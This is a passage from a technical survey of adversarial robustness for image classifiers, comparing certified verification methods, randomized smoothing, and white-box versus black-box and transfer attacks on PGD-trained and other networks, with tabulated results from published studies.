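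Each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases to check. Tjeng and colleagues therefore first computed bounds on each unit's input. If the bounds show that the input keeps one sign throughout the ball, the unit is linear there and needs no variable a. In one convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per picture remained undecided, and verification took 3.5 seconds on average. That network had been trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which tends to make a network easier to verify. A PGD-trained network with the same architecture had about 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds.

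For five networks, the verifier resolved every picture in the MNIST test set, so their exact robust accuracy is known. A picture is vulnerable if the network labels it correctly but some allowed change makes the network mislabel it. The last column below gives the share of vulnerable pictures that PGD missed.

| Training | ε | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable pictures PGD missed |
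|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| Upper bound | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Upper bound | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Upper bound | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| Upper bound | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

On the PGD-trained network, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.71 percentage points, so no black-box attack at this radius could beat PGD by more than that. This strongly supports Mądry and colleagues' expectation because it doesn't depend on anyone having tried the right attack, but the network had only two hidden layers of 200 units each. For the larger PGD-trained network, the solver ran out of time on some pictures, so the verifier could only place the true error rate between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD found an error rate of 4.10%.

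PGD did much worse at ε = 0.4, where it overestimated robust accuracy by almost ten points. That network was not trained with PGD, so its result is weak evidence about networks that are. Some of the misses may also come from a weak version of PGD. Tjeng and colleagues used a single random start when they analysed which pictures PGD missed, so restarts would probably have found more adversarial examples.

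PGD missed most often on pictures whose nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. It succeeds only if it starts somewhere that leads to an adversarial example, and there are probably fewer such starting points when the nearest example is close to the edge of the ε-ball. Tjeng and colleagues note that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside that edge, so that it looks robust under PGD but isn't.

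### Faster and looser bounds

Bound propagation avoids the search over cases. In its simplest form, interval arithmetic, the program computes a lowest and highest possible value for every unit, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a unit lie between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest value of its weighted sum is

$$\underline z=b+\sum_{w_i>0}w_i\,l_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_i\,u_i$$

where b is a constant that the unit adds. The highest value comes from swapping l and u. This takes only a few matrix multiplications, but it treats the inputs as if they could vary independently.

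Suppose two hidden units have values 1 + δ and 0.5 + δ, and the margin is the first minus the second, which is always 0.5. If δ ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, the first unit ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 and the second from 0.2 to 0.8. Interval arithmetic gives a lowest margin of 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so it fails to certify the picture even though no allowed change can alter its classification. The error usually grows with depth because each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide.

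Tighter methods bound each unit by linear functions of earlier ones, which would let δ cancel in this example. They still have to approximate undecided ReLUs, for instance by allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best such bounds certified less than half the true ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example. A network that is robust at ε = 0.1 might therefore be certified only up to 0.05, although any certificate from a loose bound is still valid.

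Networks can also be trained to have tight bounds. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma train a network on a weighted sum of two losses, one computed on images perturbed by PGD and one computed from interval bounds. Training on interval bounds alone works better than training on linear bounds, even though linear bounds are tighter. One explanation they cite is that tighter bounds make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. After training, they certify the network with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with a search over undecided ReLUs.

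Another approach is to limit how sensitive the whole network can be. If L is the network's Lipschitz constant, changing every pixel value by up to ε can change any class score by at most Lε. The margin can then fall by at most 2Lε, so the prediction is safe for any ε below the margin divided by 2L. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.1, that certifies a radius of 0.05, which is more than 8/255. The calculation takes a single run of the network. Brau and colleagues explain that for standard networks, the easily computed estimate of L, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too large to be useful. Researchers therefore design layers whose constant is at most 1.

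### Randomized smoothing

These methods either scale poorly to large networks or restrict how people build them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) instead turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label.

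Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

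The proof considers the worst f that would produce these probabilities. Changing the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. With two classes, the most label A can lose is when f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, in which case its probability falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, this is about 74% for a change of length 0.32 and reaches 50% at 0.64, where label A can lose the vote. Every other f with the same probabilities does at least as well. The proof doesn't depend on f's architecture or gradients, so gradient masking can't undermine it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the probabilities alone cannot justify a larger region.

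Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues guessed the most common label from 100 noisy copies, then used 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A, and set p_B to one minus that bound. The chance of issuing a false certificate for a given picture was at most 0.1%, so up to ten false certificates across 10,000 certified pictures would be unsurprising. The sample size also limits the radius, which is only about 3.8σ (1.9 when σ = 0.5) even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same label.

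The theorem applies only to g, so an operator who certifies g but deploys f has no guarantee, and f may be easy to fool. Running g is slower, because each prediction takes many runs of f. In practice, g's prediction is estimated from a limited number of copies, and g abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. The certificate rules out a different label, up to the stated confidence, but an attacker can still make g abstain often by pushing the vote close to a tie within the certified radius.

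### One norm, one radius, and a cost in accuracy

A certificate in one norm may give little protection in another. If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The ℓ2 certificate of 0.64 in the example covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.9/255. It also gives no guarantee for a change of ℓ2 length 0.65, or for a small rotation that alters many pixel values by large amounts.

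Certifying robustness at larger radii reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 had 67% accuracy without attack and 49% certified accuracy. For a radius of 3.0, which required more noise, the best classifier had 44% accuracy without attack and 12% certified accuracy.

The program that issues the certificates can also have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, a method based on Lipschitz constants. In one demonstration, a model appeared to be certified on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Numerical shortcuts can also make certificates invalid. A common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small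 and a certified radius that is too large.

### The gap between certified and measured accuracy

In Melis and colleagues' June 2026 comparison for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the highest certified accuracy is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The best ReLU network, which Melis and colleagues trained, reaches 35.84%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) likewise describes Lipschitz-based methods as the state of the art for certified training in this setting. For the same norm and radius, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in Bunzel's survey is the MeanSparse model's 75.28%, 34.9 percentage points above SortNet's certified accuracy.

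The two figures describe different networks, so this gap does not mean that an attacker could fool the MeanSparse model on another 34.9% of pictures. SortNet labels only 54.84% of unattacked pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy could not be higher than that. This limit is already 20.4 points below 75.28%, which accounts for more than half of the gap. The networks also differ in size and training data. Melis and colleagues used seven-layer networks and the standard training set, while the CIFAR-10 model that Brau and colleagues call the empirical state of the art learned from 300 million generated images.

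The gap shows that nobody has yet trained a network that matches the accuracy of the best PGD-style models at this radius and can also be certified. This is less difficult at 2/255, where Melis and colleagues' network has a certified accuracy of 65.08%.

Comparing the two kinds of figure on the same network is more informative. Melis and colleagues started from a PGD-trained "teacher" and trained a certifiable "student" with the same architecture to imitate its outputs. These are the results at 8/255:

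| Network | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Certifiable student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so no attack, black-box or white-box, could reduce it to more than 0.85 points below its accuracy under AutoAttack. Obtaining this guarantee lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 20 points.

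The teacher's figure of about 0% means that the verifier failed, not that an attack succeeded. Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on ten pictures with a limit of 1,000 seconds and certified none. Ten is a small sample, since a verifier that could certify a quarter of all pictures would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. The teacher may well be almost as robust as it appears under AutoAttack, but the verifier's results can't rule out a black-box attack that does much better, so the evidence for PGD-trained networks of this size has to come from running the attacks.

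## Controlled experiments on PGD-trained classifiers

A fair comparison of attackers uses the same target, images and perturbation set, and varies only what each attacker can access. Mądry and colleagues ran the first such comparison on PGD-trained networks. It was small by current standards, but it showed how much a transfer attack depends on the surrogate.

### The original transfer tests

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with PGD at ε = 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box PGD attack. They then tested it on PGD examples transferred from two surrogate networks with the same architecture. Accuracy was 64.2% when the surrogate was also PGD-trained, from a different random initialization, and 86.0% when the surrogate was trained only on clean images.

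The attack with the ordinary surrogate therefore lowered the target's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 23.1 for the attack with the PGD-trained surrogate and 41.5 for the white-box attack.

The MNIST network, at ε = 0.3, had 98.8% accuracy without attack and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack. PGD examples from an independently trained copy reduced accuracy only to 95.7%, even with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The best transfer attack, a single FGSM step on a different convolutional architecture, reduced it to 95.4%. That is slightly stronger than white-box FGSM, a weak attack that reduced accuracy to 95.6%, but much weaker than white-box PGD.

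An appendix to the 2017 paper compares more pairs of CIFAR-10 networks. The "wide" network has the same layers as the "simple" one but ten times as many filters in most of them. The table gives the target's accuracy, and every attack in it uses seven-step PGD.

| Target | No attack | White-box | From simple, ordinary | From simple, PGD-trained | From wide, ordinary | From wide, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
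| Simple, PGD-trained | 79.4% | 47.1% | 78.1% | 57.7% | 77.9% | 65.2% |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 50.0% | 86.4% | 72.1% | 86.0% | 64.2% |
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 71.8% | 1.4% | 75.6% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 4.1% | 10.9% | 79.1% | 0.0% | 79.7% |

Attacks from ordinary surrogates hardly lowered the accuracy of either PGD-trained target. Attacks from PGD-trained surrogates did much more damage, especially when the surrogate had the target's architecture. With matching architectures, the transfer attack lowered accuracy about 67% as much as the white-box attack did on the simple network (21.7 points versus 32.3) and about 62% as much on the wide one (23.1 versus 37.3). Against ordinary targets, PGD-trained surrogates were far less effective than ordinary ones.

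White-box PGD was the strongest attack on both PGD-trained networks, as Mądry and colleagues expected. On the wide, ordinarily trained network, however, adversarial examples from an independent copy reduced accuracy to 0.0%, while white-box PGD reduced it to 4.1%, or 3.5% with twenty steps. PGD with these settings was therefore not the best white-box attack on this network.

PGD examples transferred between two wide PGD-trained networks left 64.2% accuracy, compared with 57.7% between two simple ones. Mądry and colleagues also concluded from this that larger networks resist transfer better. But the wide network was more accurate without attack, and it lost 26.5% of that accuracy, nearly the same share as the simple network's 27.3%.

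These tests probably understate what a transfer attacker could do, because each used one surrogate and a basic attack, without momentum, random transformations or an ensemble. An attack's white-box strength was also a poor guide to how well it transferred. When the attacker had the weights, PGD with a loss that compares class scores reduced the wide PGD-trained network's accuracy to 46.8%, almost as low as ordinary PGD did. The same attack reduced accuracy only to 78.7% when the adversarial examples were made on the PGD-trained copy.

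### Angles between gradients

To find out why robust networks resist transfer attacks, Mądry and colleagues trained pairs of MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each test image, they measured the angle between the two networks' loss gradients. For comparison, they measured the angle between gradients for random pairs of images in one network.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and two random directions in 784 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The gradients of two ordinary networks were somewhat better aligned than random directions. After training on FGSM examples, the gradients were much less aligned, and accuracy on transferred examples was much higher.

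Mądry and colleagues also plotted the loss along the line from a few images to their attacked versions. For ordinary networks, the target's loss started to rise soon after the surrogate's. For FGSM-trained networks, the target's loss rose later and more slowly.

They did not measure angles for PGD-trained networks, so this supports their account of those networks only by analogy. The accuracy figures in the table are direct evidence, and suggest that two PGD-trained networks still have a good deal in common. If their gradients were unrelated, adversarial examples from one could not have reduced the other's accuracy by a quarter.

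### The public challenge and the MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other researchers to attack the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For MNIST, they trained two networks with the same architecture and method but different starting weights. They published one and kept the other secret, so attackers could use the published network as an almost ideal surrogate for the secret one. Researchers who had the weights, including Gowal and colleagues, later improved only modestly on the original PGD attack.

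The public and secret MNIST networks turned out to work in much the same way inside. Each used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those filters had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$$

for one pixel value x, so its output is zero until x passes a threshold. With α = 1, a pixel value below β − ε stays under the threshold whatever the attacker does to it. The two networks also favoured and disfavoured similar classes in their last layer. Mądry and colleagues tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test picture.

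Thresholds can also keep PGD from finding useful directions. Suppose β = 0.5 and ε = 0.3. A pixel value of 0.1 can reach only 0.4, so the filter blocks every allowed change to it. A pixel value of 0.3 can reach 0.6 and switch the filter on, but the filter's gradient is zero at 0.3, so PGD gets no signal through this filter to raise the value. A random start may lift the value past 0.5, where the gradient returns. This may be one reason restarts helped on MNIST, where 20 restarts lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3% at 100 steps. Square Attack would not have this problem because it uses no gradients.

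### RobustBlack

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers published many stronger black-box attacks but tested most of them on undefended networks, often at ε = 16/255. Djilani and colleagues ran these attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks at the stricter RobustBench limit of 4/255. They used the same 5,000 validation images as RobustBench, and all the attacks were untargeted.

Their first comparison involved two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The transfer attacks used an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. BASES and TREMBA, which combine surrogates with queries, used ten and four ordinary networks. Square Attack and SignFlip used no surrogate and could make up to 1,000 queries per picture. (SignFlip sees only labels. It flips the signs of random entries in the perturbation and keeps the changes that help.)

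On the ordinary network, LGV succeeded on 90.11% of images, TREMBA on 89.56% and BASES on 81.08%. The next table gives success rates on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and on Swin-L, a much larger transformer that had the highest robust accuracy of the nine defended models in the study. All figures are for 4/255.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Weights, plus queries | 43.84% | 25.98% |
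| Square Attack | Scores | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | Labels | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | Ordinary surrogates and scores | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | Ordinary surrogates and scores | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| LGV | Ordinary surrogate | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| Momentum | Ordinary surrogate | 1.68% | 0.56% |
| Universal perturbation | Ordinary surrogate | 1.02% | 0.21% |

Robust accuracy is lower than these success rates might suggest, and RobustBench lists it as 34.96% for the ResNet-50.

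Every black-box attack did much worse than AutoAttack on both models. Square Attack was clearly the best black-box attack, which fits the weakness of hybrid attacks described earlier. TREMBA did worse than Square Attack even though it could make about 4,000 queries per image, four times as many.

Attackers did worst of all when they had to choose one perturbation in advance and add it to every picture. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, had found the same on CIFAR-10, even though they computed the perturbation with full access to the target. It cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 9.2%, but lowered a PGD-trained network's only from 87.25% to 86.1%. This follows almost directly from robustness to PGD, because a PGD attacker could choose the same universal perturbation for each picture.

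A score-based attacker can get much closer to a white-box one than the table suggests. These Square Attack runs stopped at 1,000 queries per picture, against 5,000 inside AutoAttack, and more queries would break more pictures. On the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, where Croce and Hein allowed 5,000 queries, Square Attack alone caused 79% of the drop in accuracy that the full AutoAttack caused, compared with 37% on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The datasets and radii differ too, so the extra queries may explain only part of this difference.

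Small differences between the transfer attacks mean little. Djilani and colleagues' error bars show only the variation across three runs on the same images. A different sample of 5,000 images would typically change a rate of 3% by about a quarter of a percentage point, so LGV and BASES are indistinguishable on the ResNet-50.

### Larger budgets

Djilani and colleagues tested whether the two hybrids had low success rates on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 simply because they ran out of steps or queries. With four times the computation, TREMBA's success rate rose from 3.56% to 5.24%, and BASES stayed at about the same level (2.56%). Both rates remained far below those on the ordinary network.

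A larger radius helped much more:

| Attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1.53% | 3.53% | 10.52% |
| BASES | 2.83% | 5.09% | 13.76% |
| TREMBA | 3.56% | 9.52% | 32.67% |

At 16/255, doubling TREMBA's queries again raised its success rate, from 32.67% to 37.79%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible, which fits the BASES results (13.76% to 14.05%) but hardly fits TREMBA's. Even so, the momentum attack reached only 10.52% at 16/255, while AutoAttack reached 43.84% at 4/255.

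The paper reports that Square Attack's success rate fell from 79.04% on the ordinary ResNet-50 to 16.06% on the robust one, but adversarial training may not account for the whole difference. The 16.06% was measured at a radius of 4/255, since a separate table for that radius repeats it. The 79.04% may have been measured under different conditions, because the paper also reports that Square Attack reached 79% when the radius was 16/255 and the query limit was doubled.

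### Does AutoAttack predict black-box robustness?

Djilani and colleagues suggest that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. Among their nine defended models, those that were more robust to AutoAttack were generally more robust to black-box attacks too. AutoAttack's success rate was 50.53% against the weakest model, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and 25.98% against Swin-L. Square Attack's success rates against the same two models were 20.58% and 8.65%.

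This evidence is useful for large differences in robustness but less useful for small ones. Among four large models that one group had trained with the same recipe, AutoAttack's success rate ranged from 25.95% to 28.01%, while Square Attack's ranged from 8.56% to 8.90%. Among three ResNets from another group, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 50.53% to 42.87% as model size increased, but the momentum attack's rose from 1.28% to 1.68% and then fell to 1.34%.

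The nine models also come from only four papers, and the stronger ones differ from the weaker ones in architecture, size, pretraining and data augmentation, so it isn't clear which of these made them harder to attack as black boxes. Djilani and colleagues credit the extensive data augmentation, and suggest that it gives the targets decision boundaries unlike the surrogate's. That could explain why transfer attacks failed, but not why Square Attack did, because it doesn't use a surrogate.

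### Attackers with robust surrogates

All the ImageNet transfer results so far come from ordinary surrogates, the kind that barely worked in 2017. An attacker who suspects that the target is robust can instead use a robust network as the surrogate, and RobustBench has many available to download.

Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks using an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate instead of an ordinary one. For the attacks that use several surrogates, they added a robust Swin-B. Each cell below gives the success rate with ordinary surrogates and then with robust ones, again at 4/255. GHOST is a transfer attack that randomly perturbs the surrogate's skip connections at every step, which imitates an ensemble of networks.

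| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 51.62% → 15.96% | 0.98% → 12.44% | 0.51% → 8.94% |
| GHOST | 49.36% → 17.95% | 1.13% → 14.15% | 0.53% → 8.16% |
| BASES | 81.08% → 17.94% | 2.36% → 11.95% | 1.26% → 12.55% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% → 67.54% | 4.06% → 10.58% | 1.25% → 4.40% |
| LGV | 87.39% → 81.34% | 2.17% → 2.78% | 1.10% → 1.57% |

On Swin-L, using robust surrogates raised BASES's success rate tenfold, from about 5% of AutoAttack's to almost half of it. The momentum attack reached a success rate of 8.94% without querying the target, slightly higher than Square Attack's with 1,000 queries. The claim that adversarial training nearly eliminates transfer attacks therefore holds only when the attacker uses non-robust surrogates.

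The BASES result reflects nearly the best case for the attacker, because Swin-B and Swin-L have the same type of architecture and the same group trained both with the same recipe. But the momentum attack had only the WideResNet, a convolutional network from a different group, and still improved more than tenfold. A real attacker might do better than any of these attacks, because the study did not test an independently trained copy of the target, which was the most damaging surrogate in 2017.

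LGV barely improved because its extra training had in effect turned the robust surrogate back into an ordinary one. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of the networks this training produced, and all of them had 0% robust accuracy, while ten networks that GHOST derived from the same surrogate averaged 51.54%. This loss of robustness also explains why LGV still fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.34% of pictures. Against a robust target, it therefore helps if the surrogate is robust at the time of the attack, not merely derived from a robust network.

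Gradient measurements support the same conclusion. Djilani and colleagues calculated the average cosine between the gradients of each surrogate and each target on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust targets were better aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. Mądry and colleagues had not made this measurement for PGD-trained networks. The result is consistent with the shared-features explanation of transfer.

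Robust surrogates lowered success rates against the ordinary ResNet-50 by about 35 percentage points on average. An attacker who doesn't know how the owner trained the target therefore has to guess, or use a few queries to find out. Djilani and colleagues regard this as a limit on adaptive attacks. The limit seems fairly weak, since an attacker who can submit two versions of a picture can try one from each kind of surrogate.

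### Slightly robust surrogates and the study of 36 models

Djilani and colleagues discuss two studies of surrogates with only a little robustness. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that adversarial examples from non-robust networks do not transfer to adversarially trained ones. Its robust source model, a ResNet-50 with basic adversarial training, is only slightly robust by current standards. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2024) trained surrogates on mildly perturbed images and found that examples transfer better when the surrogate is smoother and when its gradients are more like the target's.

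The largest experiment of this kind, in *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures, both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The adversarially trained versions were produced with "free" adversarial training, a variant of PGD training that needs less computation. It repeats each batch of images several times and, on each pass, uses one gradient calculation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Perturbations were limited to 2/255 during training.

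The transfer tests used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with both versions of each. The adversarial examples were generated with MIG, a momentum attack that averages the surrogate's gradients over copies of the image that brighten in steps from black to normal. The perturbation limit was 16/255, and the test set had 2,000 ImageNet images. The figures are average accuracies, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

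| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust surrogates were again far more effective against robust targets. This held both within and between the two kinds of architecture. The effect was strongest between convolutional networks, where the targets' accuracy fell to 9.02%.

Awad and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because a defence that protects one model also makes that model a better source of attacks on others. They suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on meaningful parts of a picture, which other networks also use. In their example, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while the ordinary version relied on the texture of its feathers and patches of background. The explanation is plausible, but a few example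 pictures are weak evidence for it.

The 13.16% accuracy does not show that robustness fails to carry over to transfer attacks, because the attack radius was eight times the one used in training, and the targets had little white-box robustness even at much smaller radii. Under twenty steps of white-box PGD at 5/255, none of the 36 adversarially trained networks kept more than 12.80% accuracy. An attacker with a robust surrogate thus needed more than three times the radius to do about as much damage as an attacker with the weights. The two tests used different samples of images, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

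The two ImageNet studies got opposite results against ordinary targets. In the experiments of Awad and colleagues, robust surrogates also worked better against these targets, leaving 26.58% accuracy instead of 32.88%, but in RobustBlack they worked much worse. The most likely explanation is the strength of the training. Surrogates trained at 2/255 may be smooth enough for their perturbations to transfer well while still relying on many of the features that ordinary networks use. A strongly robust surrogate relies on fewer of those features. The larger attack radius could also contribute, but neither study varied it separately from training strength.

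These results affect how to read the transfer tests in papers on new defences. For example, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare ways of updating the weights during adversarial training in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. They define their attacker as white-box and add transfer attacks as a check on practical risk. The value of such a check depends almost entirely on the source of the examples. With ordinary sources, the 2017 CIFAR-10 network would have seemed nearly invulnerable, at 86.0% accuracy. Djilani and colleagues found that none of the papers behind the top 20 defences on the RobustBench ImageNet leaderboard had considered how the new model might help black-box attackers.

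### An ensemble that ranks well but transfers badly

One exception to this pattern in RobustBlack is an ensemble that combines the outputs of a robust Swin-L and an ordinary ConvNeXtV2-L with a nonlinear formula. Its designers wanted to keep both the robust network's resistance to attack and the ordinary network's accuracy on unattacked images.

The ensemble ranks second on the RobustBench ImageNet leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of 58.50%, just behind the Swin-L model at 59.56%. AutoAttack's success rate on it was 25.48%, the lowest of the nine models. But when the attacker used ordinary surrogates, all eleven attacks succeeded more often on the ensemble than on Swin-L. BASES succeeded on 4.77% of pictures with the ensemble and 1.26% with Swin-L, and the momentum attack on 2.00% and 0.51%. BASES also succeeded more often on the ensemble than on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 (2.83%),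 which is far less robust under AutoAttack.

Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary half of the ensemble is responsible, because perturbations from ordinary surrogates fool that half fairly often, which is sometimes enough to change the combined output. The results with robust surrogates support this explanation, since eight of the eleven attacks succeeded less often on the ensemble than on Swin-L. The momentum attack, for example, succeeded on 7.59% of pictures for the ensemble and 8.94% for Swin-L.

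The three attacks that remained more successful on the ensemble were LGV (4.90% against 1.57%), TREMBA (5.33% against 4.40%) and the universal perturbation, which succeeded on fewer than 0.4% of pictures for either model. LGV and TREMBA were also the two attacks that still fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on most pictures when they used robust surrogates.

The ensemble's rank relative to the other models changes with the kind of attack. Black-box attackers still do worse against it than white-box ones, since the best transfer-based result, 11.77% for BASES with robust surrogates, is less than half of AutoAttack's. The change in rank matters to someone choosing a model to deploy because attackers are more likely to have ordinary surrogates than robust ones, and against attackers with ordinary surrogates the model in second place is weaker by a factor of two to four for most attacks.

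### Pictures that only a black-box attack breaks

Mądry et al., Djilani et al. and Awad et al. report only overall rates, which don't show how many images a black-box attack broke but a white-box attack missed. The closest figures come from Uesato et al. and from Croce and Hein, whose tests of PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks found that at most about 0.2% of images were broken only by a query attack. Neither study's tests covered transfer attacks.

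An attack's overall success rate limits how much it can add to other attacks. The momentum attack with an ordinary surrogate succeeded on 84 of the 5,000 pictures (1.68%) against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Even if AutoAttack missed all of them, the combined success rate would rise only from 43.84% to 45.52%.

The limit is much looser with a robust surrogate. For Swin-L, BASES succeeded on 12.55% of pictures and AutoAttack on 25.98%, so together they broke between 25.98% and 38.53%. If the successes were independent, BASES but not AutoAttack would have broken about 9.3% of the pictures. In practice the overlap is probably much greater, because a picture near the decision boundary is an easy target for both attacks. Publishing which pictures each attack broke would give the exact figure without new experiments.

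## Cases in which black-box attacks beat white-box PGD

White-box attacks did more damage overall than black-box attacks on PGD-trained networks. Researchers have found the opposite on classifiers trained or defended in other ways, and in one case on Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network. Some of these black-box attacks beat PGD itself, while others beat only a weaker white-box attack.

### Training against a single gradient step

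Mądry and colleagues also trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples instead of PGD examples. The table gives its accuracy under several attacks at a radius of 8/255. All the surrogates have the same wide architecture.

| Attack on the FGSM-trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.1% |
| FGSM from a second FGSM-trained network | 92.2% |
| FGSM from a PGD-trained network | 72.8% |
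| FGSM from an ordinary network | 53.7% |
| PGD from an ordinary network | 56.5% |
| PGD from a second FGSM-trained network | 0.0% |
| White-box PGD | 0.0% |

White-box FGSM seems unable to fool this network, but FGSM run on an ordinary surrogate fools it on almost half of the pictures. PGD, the best white-box attack, beats both, fooling the network every time with seven small steps that use the network's own gradients.

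The network was more accurate on FGSM examples computed from its own gradients than on clean images, an effect called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation contains information about that label, and a network trained on such perturbations can learn to use it.

FGSM training also weakened the attack. FGSM examples from an ordinary copy reduced an ordinary wide network to 21.3% accuracy, while those from an FGSM-trained copy left it at 75.8%. The FGSM-trained network's resistance to its own FGSM examples therefore came at least partly from its gradients no longer producing strong perturbations.

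### Sharp curvature near the data

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain this by looking at what one-step training rewards. The training program lowers the loss at the FGSM point, and there are two very different ways to make that loss small. In the first, the network is robust:

$$L(\theta,x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\approx\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;0$$

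In the second, FGSM has become a bad guide to the worst case:

$$L(\theta,x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

The weights determine the gradient as well as the loss, so training can lower the measured loss by bending the loss surface close to each picture so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in an Inception-v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack, a variant of FGSM that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. On an ordinary Inception-v3, this single step produced on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack produced, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

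Plots of the loss suggest that sharp curvature in the trained network's loss surface weakens the one-step attack. Very close to a picture, the loss rises steeply along the network's own gradient. Farther out, it hardly changes in that direction, while another network's gradient leads to an adversarial example. A flat loss surface would also weaken a one-step attack, but the trained network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's, with an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10.

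If the misleading region is small, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues tried this with a random step of size α, which they followed with one gradient step of size ε − α:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(z),\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

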